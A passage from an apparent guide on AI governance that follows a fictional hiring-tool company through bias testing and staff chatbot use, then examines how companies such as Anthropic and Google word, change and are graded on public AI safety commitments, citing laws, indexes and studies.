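The comparison also cuts the cost of the investigation from €20,000 to about €1,100, because recruiters reread only the 111 applications whose result changed. They do this without knowing which model passed which applicant. They reclassify as qualified five people in group B whom the new model had rejected, all with foreign qualifications. Including them, the new model passes 355 of 455 qualified people in group B, or 78.0%, which is 3.9 points below group A and still within the limit. The ratio fell mainly because the new model passes more qualified people in group A and fewer unqualified people in group B.

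The lead approves the new model on condition that applications with foreign qualifications go to recruiters without a score until the engineers correct the fault. The company also tells its American customers about the ratio, because a regulator could treat it as evidence against them. The investigation can't reveal a mistake that both models make, because it involves rereading only the changed results.

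If the new model had failed the test, the company could not have retrained it and might have been tempted to adjust its scores instead. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six such adjustments on a system that predicts which students will complete their courses, using 168,550 records from an Ontario college and working under the restrictions a vendor would normally impose. The adjustments moved errors between groups without consistently reducing them. One made the system almost equally likely to predict success for men and women who went on to succeed. But among students who went on to struggle, the share it wrongly expected to succeed, whom advisers would never have contacted, rose from 56% to 84% for women and from 41% to 73% for men.

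Two of the other adjustments treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one, so they favoured international students, whom the system already rated more highly than domestic students. McConvey and colleagues call it "fairness theatre" when the figures on a dashboard improve but people face the same errors or worse ones. They studied one college and simulated the vendor's restrictions, so other systems may respond differently.

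The example company has more options than the college, because it writes the model's instructions and decides which parts of a CV the model reads. It would adjust those first and rerun the whole test after each change, while customers stayed on the old model. If no change worked before the old model's withdrawal date, it would switch to the second supplier or suspend scoring.

### Staff use of general AI tools

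None of these checks apply when a support employee pastes an applicant's CV and complaint into a public chatbot and asks for a polite reply. The employee may have sent personal data to a firm that has no contract with the company, and the reply may give a false reason for the rejection.

Most companies try to prevent this with principles for staff. The Institute of Business Ethics, a British organisation that promotes ethical business, and its research partner Acteon interviewed senior leaders in ethics, AI and technology roles about how well such principles work. According to Checkpoint eLearning's *Why Good AI Principles Don’t Always Change Behaviour* (2026), many said that staff got little training in thinking critically about what AI produces. Some felt that adopting AI seemed to matter more than using it responsibly. Some had no clear way to find out what staff were doing, so they could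 miss gaps between principles and practice. The interviews are good evidence that leaders often don't know how staff use AI, but weak evidence of how staff do use it, because they record leaders' impressions of other people's behaviour.

The researchers describe three tensions that organisations have to balance: between enablement and control, between technology approval and human accountability, and between efficiency and culture. All three could arise in the example company's support team. If the company bans chatbots, staff may use them on their own phones. If the IT department approves one, staff may assume its answers are approved too. And an employee with a target of 40 replies a day has little reason to check the chatbot's answers.

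Asking staff to be careful with data gives them a lot of extra work. *Towards Human-Centered RegTech* (2025) found that professionals removed sensitive details by hand and made their prompts less specific, but did not think this was enough. The company instead buys a chatbot under a contract that forbids the vendor from training on what staff enter, and adds a filter that removes applicants' names and addresses. The filter will miss some details, such as an unusual job title that identifies one person, so staff still need to know what not to paste.

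Every three months, the lead gives the support team ten drafted replies, three of them containing a planted error, to see whether people check the chatbot's answers. If the team misses more than one error, its manager has to reduce the daily target or change how the team works, since a reminder about the principles probably won't help. The lead also asks staff which other tools they use. Someone who admits to pasting a CV into a public chatbot gets help deleting it and no reprimand, because otherwise the next person will keep quiet.

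## Publishing commitments and changing them later

Customers and applicants can see the example company's website, but not its requirements, release gates or correspondence with the supplier. On the website, the company still promises that the tool is fair, transparent and under human control. The promise of fairness has become awkward since the company approved a model that passes group B at 0.77 times the rate of group A. The company had reasons for approving the model, but it doesn't give them on the website.

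Companies publish commitments to win the trust of customers, recruits and regulators, some of whom then make decisions based on them. The responsible AI lead can change an internal rule fairly easily, but if the company changes a public commitment, readers may think it has broken a promise.

### Choosing the words

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, makes promises of very different strengths in its frontier safety framework. The table draws on version 3.0 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and on a safety roadmap goal recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*.

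| Wording | Example | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| "Will" | Publish a risk report every three to six months | Whether the report appears on time |
| "Will", if something is true of competitors | Delay a highly capable model until there is a strong argument that it is safe, if Anthropic is clearly in the lead | Very little, because Anthropic judges whether it is in the lead |
| "Will aim to" | Keep redactions in public reports to a minimum | Almost nothing |
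| A public goal with a date | By January 2027, get at least as good as outside testers at finding ways round its safeguards | Whether Anthropic reports success, and on what evidence |
| A recommendation to the industry | Secure the most capable models against well-resourced attackers | Nothing about Anthropic alone |

"Will" suits actions a company controls, such as running a test. "Aim to" is more honest for research, because nobody can promise a discovery, but it is of little use without a date and a progress report. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments" and promises to grade its progress publicly.

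The example company promises actions rather than test results, and it publishes the results. It doesn't promise that its tool will always pass the bias test, because even a perfectly fair tool would fail with about one test set in ten, and the company would eventually break that promise by chance. It would already have broken a promise to keep the ratio of pass rates above 0.8.

| The founders' promise | New wording |
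|---|---|
| The tool is fair | We will run our bias test before each release and after each model update, and publish the results within 30 days, including failures |
| The tool is transparent | We will show an explanation with every score, and publish the share of explanations that pass our accuracy test in each language |
| The tool is under human control | Our screen will not let a recruiter reject an applicant before opening the CV. Employers who use their own HR software may not have this safeguard |

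The last sentence will cost the company some sales. Without it, though, an applicant could reasonably believe that the safeguard applies to every employer.

An organisation should also name who can grant exceptions to a promise. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, normally approve risk reports. If competitors' risks play a major part in the case for going ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on the policy, must also approve the report. This additional approval is sensible because, when a launch is late, it is easy to accept the argument that rivals are doing the same thing.

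What a promise covers matters as much as how strongly it is worded. Wilfley and colleagues found "ethics" or a related word in only 16 of OpenAI's 424 web articles, and 11 of those used it just once. The article that used it most was about a new chief compliance officer whose previous job title at Uber had included the word. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them used such a word in the text. Its academic publications used these words more often, in 31 of 180, and two of the three that used them most had outside co-authors.

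Wilfley and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence of ethics-washing, but word counts are weak evidence of conduct. Their data include a surge in the word "policy" in 2017 and 2018 that had little to do with governance, because in reinforcement learning a policy is the rule by which a program chooses its actions. The vocabulary still affects what outsiders can hold a company to. Someone who suspects a model of treating job applicants unfairly will find little to cite in a promise about catastrophic risk.

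### When a promise has legal force

Several laws now build on voluntary frameworks, and California's SB 53 does so most directly. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk, so a company's own wording becomes legally binding. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices, but SB 53 does not make any particular voluntary standard compulsory.

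SB 53 also requires a developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

The New York dates below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois dates from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

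| Law or code | What it does with voluntary material | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Makes large frontier developers publish and follow a framework | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Makes them publish a framework and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Adds annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
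| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet duties in the AI Act | The duties began in August 2025; the Act's timetable allowed fines from August 2026 |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act | Gives a defence to some firms that follow NIST's generative AI profile or a similar framework | In force since January 2026 |

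The Texas defence helps a firm only if it finds its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the profile, so downloading the profile and never looking for violations gives no protection. Colorado's 2024 AI Act, aimed at uses such as hiring, offered a similar defence for following NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001. But legislators postponed the Act before it took effect, so the example company's lawyers should read the current text before relying on that defence.

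Enforcing a company's own promises gives the company a reason to promise less. It can also divide its promises between documents. Anthropic meets its statutory duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it can weaken its voluntary policy without necessarily changing the text that California enforces. But California's SB 53 also bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

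None of the frontier laws apply to the example company, but consumer law does. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive claims in any advertisement. In December 2024 it brought a case against IntelliVision, which had advertised its facial recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company lacked evidence for this claim, and IntelliVision settled. The statement "The tool is fair" is similar enough to IntelliVision's claim to be a concern.

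Under the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices, a business that says it follows a code of conduct can mislead consumers by breaking a commitment in it, provided the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified". The example company sells to employers, so this provision doesn't directly cover its sales. It still shows why lawyers like the phrase "aim to", and why a careful customer should ask what the company would be willing to commit to without that phrase.

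### How Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), if a model needed safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic would first look for temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If it found none, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place.

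An escape clause in a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protections, on the grounds that Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. Anthropic would have to acknowledge that total risk and press the US government to act.

Version 3.0 removes the commitment to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves some of the most demanding security measures into the second group. It also adds the roadmap and the risk reports. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information they would need to judge the risk.

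In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says that the old policy had worked in some ways. It had pushed staff to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar frameworks within months. But three things had gone wrong:

- **The thresholds were ambiguous.** Claude models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low. The tests weren't enough to show that it was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.
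- **Governments moved slowly.** Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade them to act, and it now saw them putting competitiveness first.
- **One company couldn't meet the highest requirements alone.** Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

All this was based on the argument that if Anthropic paused and its rivals didn't, the least careful developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research.

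Of these arguments, only the fear of falling behind competitors explains why a company would give up its commitment to pause. Ambiguous tests are a reason for caution, and version 2.2 already required Anthropic to treat a model as over the threshold if it couldn't show otherwise. If governments are slow to act, a company can lobby harder. Anthropic also acknowledges in version 3.0 that the competitive situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

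Williams and Freund, researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, they argue that Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise and fall behind. It could keep the promise and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to understate how much risk its own models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, and point out that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

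Williams and Freund still have several objections. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger was serious, and a report that calls the risk unacceptable while justifying a release won't have the same effect. Other companies may copy the retreat but not the new reports. Anthropic also sets its own goals, grades its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggest some modest promises it could have made regardless of what competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability level.

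They also describe a change in Anthropic's starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals did not match them. Now it starts with weaker ones and will raise them if rivals raise theirs, or if it has a clear lead.

### Was it a broken promise?

Anthropic had always publicly reserved the right to revise the policy. Critics reply that its staff encouraged people to believe the policy was more binding than that. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a sceptic that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Some people relied on such assurances when deciding whether to support Anthropic.

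Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should face consequences for having made the promise. Mowshowitz broadly agrees, and credits the company for announcing the change instead of quietly breaking the policy later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, says he never believed the policy.

The critics have the better argument. A company should correct people when it knows they are relying on a stronger promise than the one it wrote, and Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic failed to do so. At the example company, a salesperson who tells a customer that "a human checks everything" has also made a promise, whatever the company has published on its website.

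The timing of the change also invites suspicion. Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had the risks under control if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) said in its public log of the policy that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder. Version 3.0 removed the threshold two weeks later.

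Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic removed the threshold because it was badly designed or because a model was close to reaching it. The reason may be innocent, since Anthropic had already committed to reporting on the risk of sabotage by such models, and it published a report on Opus 4.6 the same day. A rewrite of this size must also have begun well before February.

### What Anthropic did next

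Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July and still listed version 3.4 as the latest on 2 December (Anthropic, 2026). The changelog in the current *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives the reasons for the revisions.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 3.1, April | Says that Anthropic may pause even when the policy doesn't require it; clarifies the threshold for automated AI research |
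| 3.2, April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3, May | Revises the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4, July | Revises the AI research threshold again; requires Anthropic to disclose when it has redacted a report; guarantees fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance |

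Some of these changes strengthen oversight and others loosen it. The threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to word a promise about something new. In version 3.0, a model crossed the threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress into one. Readers asked whether that meant doubling the speed of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, and version 3.1 specified the speed of progress. Version 3.4 addressed the case where progress would have slowed to half its old speed without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old speed. The tools have then doubled the speed compared with having no tools, but Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed, because overall progress isn't accelerating.

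That is a reasonable clarification, but it makes the threshold harder to reach, and Anthropic was getting close. In November, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it had met the AI research threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing and notes that Anthropic did not think its newest released model had reached the threshold. A company can be sued for misleading investors in a securities filing, so Anthropic's lawyers have probably read this part of the safety policy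 closely.

At the end of November, Anthropic did something close to what it had stopped promising to do. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, revealed that it had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

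Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months means three, the delay used up almost half of such a lead. In the spring, Mowshowitz had promised to admit being wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, and the delay arguably goes part of the way towards meeting that condition.

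The delay shows that a company can hold back without a binding promise. Without one, however, nobody outside Anthropic could have predicted the delay or can check it against the original schedule, and Anthropic has published no rule for when it must delay again. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the chief executive, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wants to slow it down and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. A rule may follow, since EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company's October roadmap includes a policy on the pace of development.

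### Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons (technologies whose main purpose is to injure people) and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

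On 4 February 2025, Google replaced the principles and removed the list. In a company blog post, the senior executives James Manyika and Demis Hassabis wrote that AI had become far more widespread since 2018. They described a global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and supports national security. In the new principles, Google promises appropriate human oversight and says it will work in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

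Human Rights Watch objected that Google had abandoned its own red lines, and said the decision showed why voluntary principles can't replace binding law. The Alphabet Workers Union complained that Google hadn't consulted its employees or the public.

The new text is much harder to test. Under the old pledge, an engineer assigned to a targeting system could have asked whether its main purpose was to injure people, and colleagues would usually have agreed on the answer. Now the engineer has to argue about whether the oversight is "appropriate".

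Competition is also a weaker excuse for Google than for Anthropic. Anthropic's promise was meant to reduce a risk that several companies create together, so it achieves less if the others carry on. A promise not to build weapons keeps a company out of that business whatever its competitors build. Google's executives seem to have changed their minds about whether a company should help democratic governments with military work. Many people would agree with them, but their post would have been clearer if it had acknowledged the change and listed the pledges Google was dropping.

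### Is a promise worth making if a company can withdraw it?

A company that looks only at its own interests will keep a promise as long as keeping it costs less than withdrawing it. Suppose the example company would lose €400,000 of business by publicly withdrawing its promise on opening CVs. It would turn down a customer worth €50,000 who wants bulk rejection, but would be strongly tempted by one worth €2 million.

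This is a serious problem for promises about frontier AI. As models become more powerful, developers lose more by falling behind, so the pressure to withdraw a promise is greatest when the promise matters most. This is roughly why Yudkowsky is cynical about voluntary commitments.

But a promise can be useful before anyone withdraws it. Anthropic built its filters partly because its policy required them, and kept them afterwards. Eleven other companies adopted similar frameworks, according to Williams and Freund, and legislators drew on these to write laws that no company can withdraw from. The example company's promise would protect applicants from every customer worth less than €400,000, which may be nearly all of its customers.

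A company can also make its promise depend on what competitors do, which makes sense when each would accept a delay if the others did too. Version 3.0 commits Anthropic to matching its competitors' safety if it has strong evidence that every competitor that has highly capable models, or soon will, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. One competitor that falls short is enough to release Anthropic from this commitment. Suppose there are five such competitors, and each has an 80% chance of meeting the standard. If their chances are independent, all five will meet it only about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). A promise to match the safest competitor would apply far more often, but in that case Anthropic promises only "a significant effort", not a delay.

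The main danger of a weak promise is that people rely on it. Someone who believed that Anthropic would pause had less reason to campaign for a law requiring it to. A promise with a severe penalty can also make a company reluctant to admit that the promise applies. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's argument that its old policy had this effect, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause.

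A promise that a company can withdraw is therefore worth making if withdrawing it would be public and would harm the company, and if nobody treats the promise as a substitute for law. A company can increase that harm by writing the promise into customers' contracts. The example company does this with its promise to publish test results, so a customer can leave without penalty if the company stops publishing them.

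### Rules for changing a promise

Companies sometimes improve a commitment by revising it, after they learn that a measure doesn't work or that a deadline leads to rushed tests. A good procedure makes these improvements easy to recognise, and makes it embarrassing for a company to weaken a commitment just because that is convenient. It requires the company to give notice of each change, record it, explain the reasons, and have it reviewed by someone who doesn't benefit from it.

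| | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Announced on the day it took effect | Announced on the day it took effect |
| Record | Old versions online, but no marked-up comparison for this change | The 2018 announcement stayed online, but the new post did not list what had gone |
| Reasons | A long explanation, including what had failed | A short argument about competition and democracy |
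| Review | Board approval, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | None announced |

Anthropic did considerably better, but it documented its biggest revision least thoroughly. Its changelog has marked-up comparisons for several minor versions, but the entry for version 3.0 describes it as "a comprehensive rewrite" and refers readers to the announcement. Anthropic also weakened its rule on notice, from a promise in version 2.2 to publish changes before they took effect to a rule in version 3.0 that allows publication on the same day.

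Anthropic's roadmap has a better record of changes. When the company completes or substantially changes a goal, it keeps the original wording and target date on a separate page, so readers can see whether it met the target or moved it. Without such a record, outsiders need luck and public archives to find changes. Wilfley and colleagues used the Internet Archive to discover that OpenAI had changed an article's label from "Safety & Alignment" to "Safety". That change hardly matters, but a company could remove a pledge just as quietly.

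The reviewer matters most when a company has just missed its own target. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of model tests three days after its three-month deadline. Its next policy extended the interval to six months. Anthropic argued, plausibly, that frequent deadlines led to rushed, lower-quality tests. But the people who had missed the deadline also benefited from the longer one, so somebody else should have checked whether four months would be enough.

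The example company adopts the same four rules. It gives 60 days' notice of any change that weakens a promise, which is enough time for an employer to object or start looking for another supplier. It publishes the old and new wording side by side on its website, with the date and the reason. The board member who meets the responsible AI lead every quarter must approve the change after hearing from an employment lawyer who speaks for applicants. Changes that make a promise stricter can take effect immediately.

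The company publishes one set of bias results 33 days after a release, missing its 30-day limit, and the head of product proposes a new limit of 60 days. The lead first records the late publication on the website as a broken promise, so that it stays on record if the limit changes. The board member then asks what caused the delay and learns that the recruiters' rereading, which happens only when the test returns "refer", took two weeks longer than planned. The company keeps the 30-day limit for test results and adds a separate 60-day limit for the findings of an investigation.

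## Checking whether commitments are kept

The example company promised to publish its bias results by a deadline, so it knows that one set was three days late. Few promises are that easy to check. People who try to check them also measure different things, so their results can seem contradictory even when they are compatible.

### Four things a check can measure

A check can show that a document exists, that a process runs, that decisions change, or that harm decreases. The table applies all four kinds of check to the example company's promise that recruiters can't reject an applicant on its screen before opening the CV.

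| What the check measures | What would show it at the example company |
|---|---|
| A document exists | The promise is on the website, and the policy contains a matching requirement |
| A process runs | Logs show that the Reject button stayed inactive until the recruiter opened the CV |
| Decisions change | Recruiters advance some low-scoring applicants after reading their CVs |
| Harm falls | Fewer qualified applicants lose an interview |

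A company can succeed on one row and still fail on the next. This company has the document and the process, but some recruiters reject each applicant three seconds after opening the CV, so they are still deciding by the score.

Most public studies of AI commitments rely on documents because outsiders can read them for free, while learning whether harm has fallen would require data on applicants, most of whom don't know how the AI tool treated them.

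### The White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked the promises that 16 companies made between July 2023 and July 2024. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. One indicator was whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Only Google and Inflection met it, by identifying such a team and showing that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks.

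Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the others in discussion with their co-authors.

The companies scored about 52% on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83% (25 of 30 points). Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off date. Average scores varied even more between commitments than between companies.

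| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Watermarking and other ways to trace AI-generated content | 4 | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 7 | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 4 | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks | 4 | 53% |
| Testing models by attacking them | 3 | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 2 | 34% |
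| Protecting model weights | 3 | 17% |

Wang and colleagues report that eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights, but their paper gives two different scores for Palantir. The text lists it among the eleven, while the detailed table gives it full marks. Using the table's score would leave ten companies at zero and raise the average to 23%, which is still poor.

A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. The company may have broken its promise, or kept it and published nothing about it. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences to potential thieves. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company earned each of the security points, so the others could probably disclose more without helping attackers.

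A point can be misleading too. Fourteen companies got full marks for watermarking, many because they make no audio or image models to watermark. All 16 earned a point for joining a forum for sharing information, since all belonged to a consortium run by the US government's AI Safety Institute, but only seven earned the point for a forum that shares information about risks. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse.

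The scores also can't show what the commitments achieved, because the study doesn't compare what companies did with what they would have done anyway. For example, every company reported its model's capabilities, but companies need to do that to sell a model.

Wang and colleagues draw three recommendations from the exercise:

- Commitments should be precise about the goal and about what evidence would be enough.
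- They should suit a particular company or role in the supply chain. Protecting model weights means little to a company that mostly uses other firms' models.
- They should let the public check them. Companies could, for example, report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they changed anything because of it.

The example company's promise to run its bias test and publish the results within 30 days does well on all three. The founders' promise that the tool was "fair" would have failed the first and the third.

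### Grades for frontier developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts read evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, including survey answers from five of the companies, and gave grades on an American university scale. The table shows the overall scores, out of 4.3, and the grades in two of the areas.

| Company | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
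|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Anthropic's C+ was the highest overall grade. "Existential safety" covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

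These grades measure how good a company's practices are in the reviewers' opinion, not whether the company keeps its commitments, so a developer that promised nothing could still get an F. But the index does contain evidence that two companies broke a commitment. Mistral and Z.ai, then called Zhipu, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and so agreed to publish a safety framework by early 2025. The Future of Life Institute found that neither had published one by June 2026.

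The reviewers also criticised companies that had rewritten their promises. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat from its commitment to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Reviewers thought that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled its pause commitments, that Meta had weakened its commitments, and that OpenAI's framework let it adjust some requirements according to what competitors did. Readers can check such criticism by comparing the old and new versions of the documents.

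The grades are harder to verify. Reviewers chose how to weight the indicators within each area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether a C means the reviewers agreed or is the average of an A and an F. The overall score weights each area equally, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing.

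The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on AI. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company that opposes such a ban may therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute. This affects only one of the 37 indicators, and the reviewers are independent experts. Still, the choice of areas also reflects the institute's priorities, and someone who cares mainly about discrimination in hiring would have chosen different areas.

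Most of the evidence concerns documents and processes, but some concerns conduct and outcomes. On whistleblowing, reviewers compared written policies with what companies did. They thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it. The assessment of current harms includes lawsuits and reported incidents as well as safety tests, though the institute acknowledges that it probably understates the real harm.

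The evidence also goes out of date quickly. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September, and Anthropic revealed its training delay in November, both after the June cut-off. These decisions were costly, and the reviewers had just criticised the two companies for weakening their written promises. An organisation choosing a supplier should therefore look at recent decisions as well as grades.

### Did transparency fall?

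*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large models on which other products are built. Its 100 yes-or-no indicators cover what each company discloses about its data, computing power, model and users. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which suggests that companies became much more secretive.

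Part of the fall comes from a change in method. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised, and 9 stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing several of its model's capabilities in general terms, but now it had to list the ones it had specifically trained the model for. A few became easier, such as those that required the five largest data sources instead of all of them.

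The 2025 index also added four companies: DeepSeek, which scored 32, Alibaba (26), and xAI and Midjourney (14 each). Without them, the average would have been about 49.

Companies have probably become less open, though the two averages don't show by how much. Seven of the nine companies scored in both years did worse the second time, and the AI developer AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, which it had disclosed in 2024. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to prepare a report on themselves, down from 74%.

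The project also shows how much a score depends on who looks for the evidence. For the six companies that sent no report, the researchers and an AI agent both searched for evidence. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company and missed information that the researchers had found on 8. When companies then saw their draft scores and responded, the scores rose by almost 10 points on average, so a company that responds can appear more transparent than one that doesn't.

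This index measures documents only. IBM's score of 95, the highest in the index's history, means that IBM disclosed a lot about its model, some of which could be unflattering. The example company can use the index to see which suppliers are likely to answer its questions, but it still has to judge the answers. It also shouldn't treat the index and the White House study as independent confirmation of each other, because two researchers worked on both and the study borrowed its method from the index.

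### Evidence from 3,000 companies

Rankings of frontier developers leave out most organisations that use AI. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO's *Responsible AI in practice* (2026) covers 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, from banks to mining firms. A language model filled in a questionnaire about each company from its public documents. Analysts checked at least 10% of the sample, and companies could correct or add to the answers about them.

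Fewer companies provided evidence about daily work with AI than about strategy. About 44% said publicly that they had an AI strategy, and 40% reported oversight by a board or committee. Only 12% reported a policy to ensure that a person oversees AI systems, and fewer than 3% reported a formal register of their AI models.

The principles-to-practice gap would produce that pattern, but so would ordinary publishing habits. Companies publish their strategies in annual reports but keep their registers on internal servers. The example company has never published its list of AI tools, so it would count among the 97% with no evidence of a register.

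The same caution applies to the finding that 76% of companies with a strategy show no evidence of policies for evaluating the quality of training data. Some of them only buy AI and have no training data to evaluate, although they should ask their suppliers about theirs.

People who repeat such figures can easily mistake not reporting an assessment for not conducting one. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO found that 72% of companies do not *report* conducting any assessment of AI's impact. Fowler (2026) writes in *The human cost of the AI governance gap*, an article about the findings, that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments". Fowler works for the foundation, so even people close to the data can make this mistake.

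The foundation's earlier sample of 1,000 companies also produced a figure of 76%, which is easy to confuse with the first. In *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, Fowler (2026) writes that 76% of companies with a strategy reported oversight by managers, while 41% gave employees access to their AI policies or required them to acknowledge them. Employees can't follow a policy they haven't seen, so it may be more useful for a manager to check access and acknowledgement at their own company than oversight.

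Surveys of executives, such as EY's, can cover practices that organisations haven't published evidence of, but they depend on executives knowing what their departments do and being willing to admit it. Someone with access to an organisation's records can check its commitments more reliably than either a survey or a review of published evidence.

### Internal audit

An internal auditor works for the organisation but not for the team under review. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* proposes that the auditor check a system before release. The auditor can also return later to see whether people followed the rules.

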